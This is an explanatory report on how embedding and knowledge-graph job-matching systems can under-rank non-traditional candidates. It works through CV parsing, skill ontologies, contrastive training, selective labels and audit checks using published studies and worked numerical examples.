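# Bias against non-traditional candidates in embedding and knowledge-graph job matching

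## How matching software ranks candidates

Job-matching software compares CVs with vacancies and sorts the candidates by apparent fit. Employers, staffing agencies and professional networks use it because a single vacancy can bring in hundreds of CVs, more than a recruiter has time to read. Recruiters usually start at the top of the list and stop well before the end, so a low rank often has the same effect as a rejection.

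Most current systems use embeddings, a knowledge graph, or both. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. A knowledge graph is a network that links skills, jobs, people and qualifications through relations such as "requires". Both draw on past records of who was hired, how employers described jobs, and which skills people listed on their CVs. Someone whose career does not resemble those records can rank lower than their ability warrants, even if no one intended it.

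### Non-traditional candidates

A non-traditional candidate is someone whose education or work history differs from that of most people hired for the job. They may have no degree, a previous career in another field, a long gap in their work history, military or informal work experience, or foreign training. The label depends on the job. A former soldier, for example, is an unusual applicant at a supermarket's distribution centre but not at a defence contractor.

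In a hypothetical case, three people apply for a job as a logistics coordinator, which involves booking transport, tracking stock and chasing late deliveries. All three could do the work well. Candidate A has a degree in supply-chain management and has held coordinator jobs. Candidate B was an army quartermaster, responsible for a unit's supplies, and has no degree. Candidate C is returning to work after four years of caring for a relative.

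Neither B nor C belongs to a protected group on those facts alone. Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026), in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, name gender, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age among the traits that EU anti-discrimination law protects. A missing degree is not on that list because training and experience can bear on whether a person is able to do the job, so employers may generally ask about them.

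Still, the groups overlap. Women take most of the long career breaks for care, and illness and disability also cause gaps. Migrants are more likely to hold foreign qualifications, older applicants have had more time to change careers, and in the United States Black and Hispanic adults hold degrees less often than white adults. When a rule marks candidates down for gaps or missing degrees, those features can therefore act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about a protected trait. But the overlap is loose, and the group harmed is not always the one people expect. Most soldiers are men, so a system that handles military wording badly will mainly hurt men, and a check that only compares men's and women's average ranks could easily miss what happened to B.

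### From a CV to a list of skills

Matching software first parses each CV, turning free-form text into a record with fixed fields. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staffing company ManpowerGroup does this. A large language model rewrites each CV in English under five headings: role, skills, expertise, education and domains. It processes the vacancy in much the same way, so "Conducteur PL" in a French advert becomes "heavy goods vehicle driver".

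Information can already be lost at this stage. Forster and colleagues warn that layout, language, formatting and cultural conventions can erase or distort a person's education, experience or gaps during CV processing. None of ManpowerGroup's five headings has an obvious place for four years of unpaid care, so the record may omit whatever C learned in that time.

Next, the software looks for skills. *Deep Learning-based Computational Job Market Analysis* (Senger, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates two tasks that people in the field often treat as one. Skill extraction finds the stretches of text that name a skill. Skill normalisation, also called standardisation, then replaces a person's own words with a standard term from a skill ontology, a structured list of skills and occupations with the relations between them.

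A common way to normalise an extracted phrase is to embed it and every entry in the ontology, then pick the nearest entry. Researchers at Britain's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE) built an open tool that works like this. ESCoE's *Making sense of skills* gives the example of "Excel", which might map to "use spreadsheets software". The nearest entry is sometimes only a rough fit. The ontology had no entry for React, a tool for building web pages, so the software assigned it to "use scripting programming", which is related but omits the specific skill an employer may have been looking for.

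In the centre's evaluation, 94% of the extracted skills were appropriate to the advert, and the software matched 88% of those to an appropriate entry, so about 83% came through both steps. However, the test used job adverts, which employers write in the vocabulary of vacancies. A quartermaster's CV is probably harder. The CV may also omit much of what B can do, because any army reader would take it for granted. *Natural Language Processing for Human Resources* (Otani, Bhutani and Hruschka, 2024) lists implied information of this kind among the problems that researchers have underexplored, and gives the example of inferring that a truck driver's job requires a driving licence.

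### ESCO and O*NET

ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations) is one of two public ontologies that appear often in this field. It belongs to the European Commission, which describes it as a kind of dictionary, and covers 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages. Each occupation has a preferred name, may have several alternative names, and has lists of essential and optional skills that experts considered relevant across Europe. Occupations are arranged in a hierarchy, with "barista" below "bartender". The links between occupations and skills are editorial judgements, which the Commission revises. In ESCO v1.2.1, published in December 2025, it reworked the links for occupations that had accumulated too many skills.

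The American counterpart is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. The O*NET 31.0 database has 1,016 occupation entries, 54,269 job titles and 18,838 task statements. For each occupation, it also includes ratings of skills, knowledge and abilities, and the associated education. The tasks link to more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which fall under 325 intermediate and 41 general ones. This layering matters for someone like B because two jobs with unrelated titles can share many activities.

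An ontology becomes useful for matching once a developer attaches people and vacancies to it. The O*NET data are already available as a knowledge graph. If a developer adds candidate B and the vacancy as nodes, each with an edge to "stock control", a path connects them without passing through a job title or a degree. If the normalisation step never produced B's edge to "stock control", that path does not exist.

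### Measuring closeness

Embeddings allow a comparison without any agreed list of skills. The model that ManpowerGroup tested, Google's EmbeddingGemma, turns a text into 768 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two arrows and ignores their length:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

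Here v is the vacancy's arrow, c is the candidate's arrow, v · c is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |v| and |c| are the arrows' lengths. The result ranges from -1 when the arrows point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how cosine similarity works. Let the vacancy be (1, 0), candidate A (0.9, 0.3) and candidate B (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the first number represents civilian logistics wording and the second military wording, although the dimensions of a real embedding have no such neat meanings. A's dot product with the vacancy is 0.9 and its length is the square root of 0.81 + 0.09, or about 0.95, so its cosine is about 0.95. B's dot product is 0.6 and its length is 1, so its cosine is 0.60.

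Suppose someone translates B's military phrases into standard skills before the model embeds the CV, and B's vector becomes (0.8, 0.5). Its length is now about 0.94, and the cosine rises to 0.85. The new wording raised B's score by 0.25 without any change in B's skills, but B still ranks below A.

Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, describe a "semantic gap" in which different people use different terms for the same thing, which makes matching worse. Embeddings partly close this gap. A search for exact words cannot connect "installation of public lighting networks" with "street lighting maintenance", while a decent embedding model will place the two near each other. Yet Yashwant and colleagues, who build a matching system that uses embeddings, say that vector search alone can under-rank candidates who express equivalent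 skills in different vocabulary.

If C's earlier jobs were in logistics, the CV may be worded much like the vacancy, and the embedding may barely reflect the employment gap, particularly when the parser leaves out dates. C is more likely to be disadvantaged later, by a filter on recent experience or by a model that processes the whole CV, including dates.

### From the full pool to a shortlist

Comparing every CV with every vacancy in detail would take too much computing, so most large systems work in two stages. Retrieval quickly picks a pool of likely candidates, and reranking orders that pool using a slower model. Retrieval is fast because the software can embed all the CVs in advance and only has to embed the new vacancy. A typical reranker is a cross-encoder, which takes the vacancy and one CV together as a single input. It is usually more accurate than retrieval, but it has to run again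 for every pair.

In its retrieval stage, ManpowerGroup's software first restricts the search to candidates within a set distance of the job. It then ranks them twice, once by vector similarity and once by keywords. The keyword ranking uses BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words. It is useful because an embedding can blur a licence class or certificate code that the law requires for the job. Finally, the software filters on availability, certification keywords and the client's exclusion list, and removes any candidate who fails one of these filters, regardless of vector similarity.

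The system merges the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. It gives each candidate a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each list, where 60 is the customary constant, and adds the two scores. Suppose B ranks 10th by meaning but 90th by keywords, because the CV lacks the expected terms. B's total is 1/70 + 1/150, or about 0.021. Someone who ranks 20th on both lists gets 1/80 + 1/80, or 0.025, and finishes ahead. So the keyword list, which protects against missing certificates, can also cancel much of the advantage B gained from the embedding.

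A candidate's position in the pool then determines whether they get a closer look. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, report that a small language model reranks the top 250 results in the company's job search and people search, so this better model never evaluates any result ranked lower. These search tools are for members in general, and LinkedIn's recruiter products may work differently, but the design is common.

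Matching software can rank many suitable candidates too low, as figures from the recruitment company OpenJobs AI show. In *Mira-Embeddings-V1*, Liang and Cao (2026) tested a reranker on 300 real job descriptions. Their baseline placed 68.89% of the qualified candidates in the pool in the top 50. Their improved model raised that to 77.55%, which still left out more than a fifth. The pool included only people whom an earlier retrieval stage had already found. In a second test, on 44,138 candidates, about 30% of those a language model judged suitable fell outside the top 200. Liang and Cao do not say who the missing people were, so the figures cannot show whether non-traditional candidates were over-represented among them.

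At the end a person looks at the shortlist. The recruiter can overrule the order, but only for candidates who are on the screen.

### What systems looked like in 2026

Companies rarely publish their matching systems in full. The best public source on current methods is TalentCLEF, an open competition whose 2026 edition asked teams to rank CVs for vacancies in English and Spanish. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat et al., 2026) compares the CV-ranking systems that twelve teams documented.

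Nearly all of the twelve teams built their systems around dense embeddings. About half added BM25 keyword search, and nine included a reranking stage. Four of those nine used a large language model for reranking. Some had the model score each candidate separately. Others used listwise reranking, in which the model receives several candidates at once and returns them in order, so a candidate's place depends partly on who else is in the batch. One team ran a tournament that compared candidates in successive rounds.

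Three teams used a skill graph. One of them, QTPride, had a language model parse each CV into structured fields, then combined rankings based on the full text, the work experience and the ESCO graph. It finished second. The winner, classum, extracted profiles of skills and tasks from the CVs and vacancies and combined many embedding models with language-model scoring. On mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when suitable candidates rank nearer the top, classum scored 0.714 and QTPride 0.663, compared with 0.383 for the organisers' baseline. The organisers conclude that going beyond plain text similarity helps. That seems right, but the systems differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gain came from the graph or any other single component.

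The organisers generated the CVs artificially, using statistics on which jobs and skills occur together in real documents. They aimed for a wide range of professional backgrounds and tested separately for gender bias. But they did not report results for people with unusual careers, so a system could do very well on this benchmark and still handle B badly.

Commercial products are moving from search boxes to agents that do part of the sourcing themselves, such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant. Mark Lobosco, a vice president at LinkedIn, told the trade newsletter ERE Weekly that the product improves with use because it learns the recruiter's preferences and "the company hiring patterns". This is a selling point for recruiters, but the benefit to candidates who do not fit those patterns is less clear.

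### Why skills were supposed to help

Older matching systems compared isolated items such as job titles. B would have almost no chance in such a system, since "quartermaster" and "logistics coordinator" share no words, and a filter on degrees would remove B before any comparison. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026) write in *TalentCLEF at CLEF2026*, the plan for the competition, that employers have since moved from managing people by role to managing them by skill. In their later overview, they hope that matching on skills can find people who can do a job even when their previous titles or career paths aren't directly related to it. The European Commission has a similar aim for ESCO, which it built as a "common language" to support job mobility.

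The argument is reasonable. People can learn the same skill at university, in the army or in an earlier job, so a system that compares skills can rely less on job titles and degrees as stand-ins. B gains most, if the translation works. C keeps the skills from before the break, and the gap need not affect the ranking.

But this argument rests on how the software is designed, and it assumes that the links between people, skills and jobs are neutral. Forster and colleagues, citing earlier work on gender, point out that skills-based models can restrict movement between typically male and typically female occupations when developers leave historical assignment patterns in place. The same could happen to B if past quartermasters rarely became logistics coordinators. The software would still compare skills, but its measure of similarity would come from those past career paths.

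## Tracing past hiring into the embedding model

Past hiring patterns can enter an embedding model through the general text used to pretrain it, the pairs of CVs and vacancies used to fine-tune it, and the career histories that some developers add. Fine-tuning deserves the closest look because it trains the model directly on recruiters' decisions.

### General pretraining text

Developers first train the model on a large body of general text. Nobody labels candidates at this stage, but the text still reflects how people have written about work. If "quartermaster" appears mostly in military history and "logistics coordinator" mostly in job adverts, the model will place the two terms further apart than the similarity between the jobs justifies. Candidate B, the former quartermaster, would start at a disadvantage before the model processed any CVs.

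It is hard to say how large this disadvantage is. In *CONFIT V2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a matching system that starts from one of two public pretrained models, E5 or Jina. Citing earlier work, they warn that such models can contain biases about gender, age and other demographics, but they do not measure these biases in E5 or Jina, and they do not examine military or career-change wording.

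In their tests on data from a recruitment company, the untuned Jina model placed 54.73% of the accepted CVs in the top 100, and fine-tuning on past decisions raised that to 82.53%. "Accepted" means that the person got an interview, so the model improved mainly at agreeing with past recruiters. Some of that agreement is valuable because recruiters know a lot about jobs, but we can't tell from the score how much of it reflects their knowledge rather than their habits.

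### How contrastive training works

Fine-tuning usually takes the form of contrastive training. The developer gives the model a vacancy, a CV that belongs with it (the positive) and one or more CVs that supposedly do not (the negatives). Training raises the similarity of the positive pair and lowers that of the negative pairs. The usual loss function, InfoNCE, is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

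s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the vacancy and the positive CV, sⱼ is the similarity for negative j, and Σ sums over all the negatives. The temperature τ is a small number that the developer sets. The loss is close to zero when s⁺ is much higher than every sⱼ, and it grows as any sⱼ approaches s⁺.

The slope of the loss with respect to sⱼ gives the force with which training pushes that negative away:

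force on j = (1/τ) × exp(sⱼ/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ))

Suppose the positive scores 0.8, the only negative scores 0.60 and the temperature is 0.05. The negative's exponential is e⁻⁴ times the positive's, or about 0.018. Its share of the total is 0.018/1.018, and dividing that by the temperature gives a force of 0.36. If the negative is a closer CV that scores 0.75, the ratio is e⁻¹, or 0.37, its share is 0.27 and the force is 5.4, about fifteen times as strong.

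Lower temperatures concentrate the push even more on the closest CVs. Yu and colleagues used 0.05 with Jina and 0.01 with E5. The table shows the push on a single negative at each temperature, with the positive still at 0.8.

| Similarity of the negative | Force at τ = 0.05 | Force at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.79 | 9.0 | 27 |

The developer wants training to push genuine near misses away strongly. A veterinary nurse's CV resembles a vacancy for a hospital nurse, for example, and the model has to learn the difference. But the same push is a problem when the near miss is a false negative, someone who could do the job but whom nobody hired. Suppose B is one of these people, with a CV that scores 0.75 because it describes stock control and transport in words close to the vacancy's. Training pushes B away with a force of 5.4, while it pushes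 an unqualified candidate at 0.60 with a force of only 0.36. So among the people past recruiters overlooked, training pushes hardest against those whose CVs are closest to the vacancy.

One mislabelled CV does little harm by itself, but training changes the model's shared parameters, so the error also affects other CVs with similar wording. Errors spread evenly across all kinds of candidates mostly make the ranking less accurate, but if they fall mainly on former soldiers or people without degrees, the model learns to treat military wording or a missing degree as a sign of a poor match.

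### Where ConFit gets its negatives

*CONFIT* (Yu, Zhang and Yu, 2024) describes the original ConFit system, built at Columbia University and the recruitment company Intellipro, which takes negative examples from two sources. Each training batch contains eight accepted pairs, and for each vacancy the system treats the other seven accepted CVs as negatives. These "in-batch" negatives require no extra data collection and are usually right, since a random accountant is rarely suitable for a nursing post. The system then adds up to eight CVs that recruiters rejected for vacancies in the batch, and up to eight vacancies for which recruiters rejected candidates in the batch. A full batch yields 192 pairs, eight of them positive.

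Yu and colleagues chose the rejected CVs as hard negatives, meaning negatives that resemble the positives, because people who apply for a job are usually already relevant to it. This makes the CVs useful for training but also risky, since a rejection may mean that the person was unsuitable or only that the recruiter had run out of interview slots.

ConFit also copies past decisions. To get more training data, it paraphrases parts of some CVs and vacancies, using ChatGPT or random word changes, and gives each new version the same decisions as the original. This adds text but no new judgements about candidates. If a recruiter wrongly rejected B, a paraphrased version of B's CV counts as a rejection too.

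Developers look beyond explicit rejections because recruiters decide on so few of the possible pairs of CVs and vacancies. For ConFit v2, the recruitment company supplied 9,469 vacancies and 41,279 CVs for training, which makes about 391 million possible pairs. Recruiters had decided on only 48,096 of them, or about 0.012%. The unlabelled CVs that rank highest for a vacancy are an obvious but unreliable source of more hard negatives. Yu and colleagues found that many came from people who were good matches but had not applied, perhaps because they were overqualified or had already taken another job.

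Their solution is runner-up mining. An early version of the model scores every pair, and the system samples hard negatives from those between the top 3% and 4%, skipping any that score higher. The researchers compared several bands using nDCG, a ranking score that is higher when good matches are nearer the top. When the model ranked jobs for candidates, it scored 66.17 with negatives from the top 1% and 71.34 with negatives from the 3% to 4% band. They concluded that many high-scoring unlabelled pairs are probably true matches. False negatives are therefore common enough in these data to hurt the model, even on a test that treats past decisions as correct.

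Skipping the top 3% protects people whose CVs are obvious matches, but it may do little for B. An able candidate whose CV is unusually worded will often score somewhat below the obvious matches, which could put them in the band that the system samples. For one vacancy and all 41,279 CVs, that band would hold about 413 people, roughly ranks 1,239 to 1,651. Yu and colleagues do not report who was in it.

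ConFit v2 has another feature that could favour conventional careers. For each vacancy, it has the language model GPT-4o-mini write an ideal CV, using a few accepted CVs as examples, and adds this CV to the vacancy text before embedding it. This improved the rankings, but it also means that the system compares every real candidate with an imagined one who probably has the usual degree and an unbroken career.

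### What the ConFit v2 researchers found in their own rankings

Yu and colleagues read 30 pairs that counted as negatives but that ConFit v2 had ranked in its top 5%. In 43% of them, the CV met every requirement and looked competitive, and nothing in the documents explained the rejection. In another 33%, the CV met every requirement but other candidates had higher degrees or more experience. Only 16.7% failed a stated requirement. So in about three-quarters of these supposed errors, the candidate was qualified on paper. The sample is small and includes only highly ranked negatives, so it cannot be used to estimate how many rejections were mistaken overall, but it does show that a rejection is weak evidence that someone could not do the job.

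The researchers examined gender in their bias analysis. They had removed gender, names, college names and company names from the CVs, but put gender back for this test. About 15% of candidates had stated their gender, and 72% of the whole dataset were men.

| Hard negatives | Gender in the training data | Men in the top 10 | Women in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected CVs | No | 70.43% | 29.57% |
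| Rejected CVs | Yes | 75.63% | 24.37% |
| Runner-up mining | No | 66.67% | 33.33% |
| Runner-up mining | Yes | 69.72% | 30.28% |

Adding gender widened the gap in both cases, and runner-up mining narrowed it. Yu and colleagues think the new negatives helped because the model could not always use gender to tell them from the positives. That is plausible, but the improvement is only four to six percentage points, and they give no margin of error. The shares also do not show whether the men and women in the top 10 were equally qualified. The analysis covers only gender, so runner-up mining could have left people without degrees worse off even as it narrowed the gap between men and women.

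### Selective labels

An employer finds out whether a candidate succeeds in a job only after hiring them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects nearly all hiring data.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for similar jobs, 800 with conventional careers and 200 with non-traditional ones. If the employer interviewed everyone, it would hire 30% of each group. But recruiters interview 80 conventional applicants and four non-traditional ones.

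| | Conventional | Non-traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would get the job if interviewed | 240 | 60 |
| Interviewed | 80 | 4 |
| Hired | 24 | 1 |
| Hiring rate among those interviewed | 30% | 25% |
| Hiring rate if everyone else counts as a failure | 3% | 0.5% |

A developer who trains only on the interviewed applicants gets rates of 30% and 25%. Both are close to the truth, but the second is based on four people. With so few interviews, there is a 24% chance that none leads to a hire, which would leave the model without an example of a successful non-traditional candidate.

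A developer who treats all unhired applicants as failures gets success rates of 3% for conventional applicants and 0.5% for non-traditional ones. Conventional applicants look six times as promising, almost entirely because of who got interviews. The 59 other non-traditional applicants who would have got the job if interviewed count as failures. More data of the same kind would not help, because ten times as many applicants would produce the same two percentages. Using an unlabelled CV as a negative in contrastive training is much the same mistake.

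The error can also keep itself going. If the model's scores decide who gets an interview, few non-traditional candidates will get one, and the employer will never collect the results that could correct the model.

### Hiring as Exploration

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this problem with records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. The jobs were in business analysis, financial analysis, data analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants but less than 5% of the hires.

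Li and colleagues built two models and compared their choices with the recruiters' choices. The standard model is a form of logistic regression that estimates each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview. They trained it on the 2,617 people whom the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then used it to choose among the 39,947 who applied from 2018 onwards. They left applicants without interviews out of the training data instead of counting them as failures. Many commercial systems count them as failures or learn to predict the recruiter's decision. Li and colleagues cite research showing that both approaches tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

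The second model starts from the same estimates but adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger when an applicant's features are rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 30% with an uncertainty of one percentage point, and another has 22% with an uncertainty of seven points. Their scores are about 32 and 36, so the second gets the interview. As the model learns the outcomes for more similar applicants, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink. Statisticians call this an upper confidence bound method. The bonus is a form of exploration, in which the employer gives up a little expected success now to learn about people it has rarely tried.

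Both models could update after every 100 applicants, but only using applicants they had selected and the company had also interviewed. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model selects 50 theatre graduates for interviews, but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, so it can learn only from those five.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
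| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The standard model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, even though it did not treat missing interviews as failures. Adding an exploration bonus raised that share to more than twice the recruiters' level. With the bonus, hiring yield was five percentage points lower than under the standard model but still far higher than the recruiters'. Women did better under both models, so training on past hiring did not hurt every under-represented group.

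The yields for the two models are estimates, because many of the people they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar people whom the company did interview. This works only if recruiters were not relying on useful information that the models lacked. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had such information, the stricter ones should have picked better candidates, but they did not.

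The random assignment also allowed a comparison of borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. Of the high scorers, 9.8% were Black or Hispanic, compared with 6.9% of the low scorers. The company also hired more of the high scorers on the standard model than the low scorers, 8.5% against 5.6%, but only 4.5% of those high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of the low scorers.

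The main models could use race, ethnicity and gender. When Li and colleagues removed these from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' level. When they gave the standard model a quota that matched the applicant pool, its hiring yield dropped to about 10%. They also ran a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily. The standard model's predictions eventually reflected the improvement, but much later than the exploration model's, because the standard model selected so few Black applicants to learn from.

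These results are limited to past records, since no employer ran the models live. A candidate counted as a success if the company chose to hire them and they accepted, so any bias among the interviewers remains in the measure. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few hundred workers. Every job required a bachelor's degree, so the study provides almost no evidence about people without one.

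Its models are also not text embeddings. An earlier version of *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) lists 106 input features, such as degree level, subject, college ranking and work experience. One feature marks a "non-traditional education", defined as attending a community college or holding an associate's degree, a two-year American qualification. But the main results compare groups by race, ethnicity and gender, so they do not show how these applicants fared.

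The lesson about labels applies to an embedding model fine-tuned on interview decisions as much as to a regression. A model that learns only from people whom a company selected has little evidence about those it rarely selected, and ranking by the best current estimate means it gathers little more. The percentages do not carry over to embeddings, and a developer cannot simply add the same bonus, because cosine similarity does not measure uncertainty. Contrastive training could well do more harm here than the standard model, because it often treats missing outcomes as negatives.

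### Career histories

Some developers train models to predict a person's next job from their earlier ones. A matching system can use these predictions to recommend vacancies or judge whether a career move is plausible. Developers can also train embeddings directly on career histories by treating consecutive jobs as positive pairs, which places occupations that often follow each other close together.

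In *JobHop*, Johary, Mara and colleagues (2025) published a large dataset for this kind of work, drawn from more than 391,000 anonymised CVs held by VDAB, the public employment service in Flanders, Belgium. A language model extracted 2.3 million jobs from the CVs, and a classifier matched each job to an ESCO occupation.

The researchers looked at the jobs people took after a career break. After short breaks, people often moved into professional, technical or clerical work. After longer ones, more went into sales, services or "elementary occupations", a category for simple and routine work such as cleaning and labouring. People with degrees were more likely to get higher-skilled work after a break, and the share who got it fell much more slowly as breaks got longer. People without degrees went into elementary occupations more often.

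These patterns do not prove that the breaks caused the lower-skilled work. People without degrees were more likely to be in elementary occupations anyway, and the comparison does not control for previous job. The occupation codes also contain errors. In a test on 600 jobs, the classifier chose the right broad group 84.7% of the time and the exact occupation 72.6% of the time.

A model that predicts the next job would learn the pattern whatever its cause. Suppose candidate C, the returning carer, used to be a logistics coordinator and has no degree, and the training data contain 100 people with the same background and a similar break. After the break, 45 became warehouse labourers, 30 went back to coordinating and 25 did other things. A well-trained model would give C a 45% probability of warehouse labouring and a 30% probability of coordinating. If the software recommends only the most likely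 job, it will recommend warehouse labouring to all 100 people, including the 30 who went back to coordinating.

Suppose that among people with degrees, 50 out of 100 went back to coordinating and 25 became labourers. The same software would recommend coordinating to C if C had a degree. The data don't measure which group was better at the job. Career histories record the jobs people took, but not those they applied for and didn't get or those they could have done.

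JobHop would also contain few examples of moves like B's into civilian logistics, because people usually stay in the same broad occupational group when they change jobs and the data include few military jobs.

*JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer release of 355,315 career histories, which replaces the single marker for a degree with five levels of education. The researchers list next-job prediction among its immediate uses, but warn that models trained on these histories may perpetuate unequal access to work and that ESCO's neutral vocabulary does not remove the bias. The extra detail makes it easier for a model to sort people by education, but it also lets an examiner test whether the model does so.

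### Checks on the training pairs

An examiner can find many of these problems before running the matcher, starting with the source of the labels. A positive label might mean that a recruiter clicked on a profile, sent a message, offered an interview or hired the person. A negative label might mean a rejection after an interview, a rejection on paper or no contact at all. The examiner should count each type separately, and count paraphrased copies separately from the originals. The examiner should also check which requirements applied when recruiters made the decisions. If an employer dropped its degree requirement last year, rejections from before then will still teach the model to prefer degrees.

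The examiner can then work out what share of the positive pairs involve non-traditional candidates, tagging them from the original CVs because parsing may have removed the evidence. Even a large dataset can contain very few such pairs per occupation. ConFit v2's recruitment data had 19,042 positive pairs. If 2% of those involved people without degrees, that would be 381 pairs, or fewer than eight on average for each of 50 occupations.

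Anyone checking for this bias needs to compare non-traditional candidates' share of positives with their share of applicants and of hard negatives within each occupation. Suppose people without degrees make up 15% of applicants for logistics jobs, 2% of positives and 20% of hard negatives. The model will very likely learn to score them lower. The same figures for surgeons would not be a concern, because the job requires a degree.

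Finally, the examiner can look for false negatives by having people who know the job review a sample of CVs, such as 100 conventional and 100 non-traditional ones drawn from the negatives that score closest to their vacancies. The reviewers should not know how the system labelled each CV or, where the job allows it, see degrees or dates. If they judged that 12 of the conventional candidates and 30 of the non-traditional ones could do the job, the difference of 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, would be good evidence that the training data more often mislabel able people with unusual careers. Reviewers may share the assumptions of past recruiters, so at least two should read each CV independently.

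How hard training pushes false negatives away matters more than how many there are. With a positive at a similarity of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.05, one false negative at 0.75 is pushed away as hard as fifteen correct negatives at 0.60 combined. The examiner should therefore ask the developer for the temperature and the similarity scores, and read the closest negatives first.

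## Checking the skill ontology and knowledge graph

A matcher that uses a skill ontology or a knowledge graph maps B's CV to a vocabulary that other people wrote. That vocabulary can lack some skills and describe some occupations in far more detail than others. The software can also link a phrase to the wrong entry, and edges in the graph can copy past associations between jobs and skills. An examiner can check for each of these faults separately.

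### Whose words the ontology uses

ESCO and O\*NET rely largely on experts. *Review of skills taxonomies* (Popov, Snelson and Baily, 2022) explains that O\*NET combines job analysts' judgements with surveys of people who do the work, and scores occupations on a common set of 177 elements. ESCO attaches much more specific skills to each occupation but gives no scores.

Other skill lists come from job adverts. Djumalieva and Sleeman built one for Nesta, a British innovation charity, using machine learning to group skills that often appear in the same advert. Lightcast, a labour-market data company, also draws on online profiles and CVs, so some of its wording comes from workers.

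| Ontology | Size | Source | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCO | 13,939 skills | Experts and consultation | Experts and officials |
| O\*NET | 177 scored elements, plus tasks and activities | Job analysts and worker surveys | Mostly job analysts |
| Nesta | About 10,500 skills | 41 million UK adverts, 2012–2017 | Employers |
| Lightcast | More than 34,000 skills | Adverts, profiles and CVs | Employers and some workers |

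Djumalieva and Sleeman see employers' wording as an advantage over the language of academics and policy makers. It certainly helps software interpret vacancies, but it helps less with B's CV, which uses the army's wording. Lightcast updates its list every two weeks, while some O\*NET data can be five years old. Frequent updates don't solve B's problem, though, because a civilian employer is unlikely ever to advertise for someone to run battalion stores.

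### Missing skills

Popov and colleagues point out that O\*NET does not evaluate military occupations. If a matcher fills in typical skills from job titles, Candidate A's title, "logistics coordinator", brings a full set of ratings, while Candidate B's military title brings none.

Lists based on adverts have different gaps. Employers often leave out skills they take for granted and fill some jobs by word of mouth. Djumalieva and Sleeman warn that their list may underestimate demand for skills used mainly by freelancers and casual workers. Unpaid family care never appears in adverts, so the skills candidate C used during the break can enter such a list only through paid care jobs.

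Developers sometimes fill gaps in the ontology by hand. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a matching system that supplements ESCO with a table of synonyms, and gives new machine-learning frameworks and software tools as examples of gaps. Software developers are likely to notice those, but less likely to notice a missing military term unless someone tests for it.

A failed link can have several causes, so it is hard to tell how many skills are missing from ESCO. In *Entity Linking in the Job Market Domain*, Zhang, van der Goot and Plank (2024) tested software on 1,824 skill mentions from job adverts, of which 813 (45%) were labelled "unknown". That label covered skills absent from ESCO, phrases too vague to link and phrases their software could not locate in the sentence. Skills absent from ESCO must therefore account for less than 45% of the mentions, but the label does not show how much less.

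A similar problem affects the figures from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. In *An Agentic Hybrid Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approach to Knowledge Graph Generation*, Jouffroy, Jouanneau and Palyart (2026) tried to link 36,037 skill phrases to Wikidata, a public knowledge base, using a language model, which linked 77% of them. They describe the other 8,294 as non-skills or noise, yet their breakdown of rejections attributes only 13.7% to the phrase not being a skill and another 11.4% to the lack of a Wikidata entry. Some of the "noise" could well be real skills with unusual names.

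To check for missing skills, an examiner can take one phrase from each of 200 conventional and 200 non-traditional CVs for the same occupation. People who know the work then search the ontology by hand for an adequate entry, without seeing what the software chose. If they find none for 6% of the conventional phrases and 18% of the non-traditional ones, the ontology is contributing to the bias, and a better language model will not add the missing entries.

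### Uneven detail

An ontology can include every relevant skill and still distort the comparison, because a kind of work that is split into more entries counts for more. Suppose the ontology has five entries for office software but only one for running a storeroom, and a vacancy lists all six. B can run the storeroom but has never used the software, so B meets one requirement in six, or 17%. Someone who knows the software but has never worked in a storeroom meets 83%. If the ontology had one entry for each kind of work, both would score 50%.

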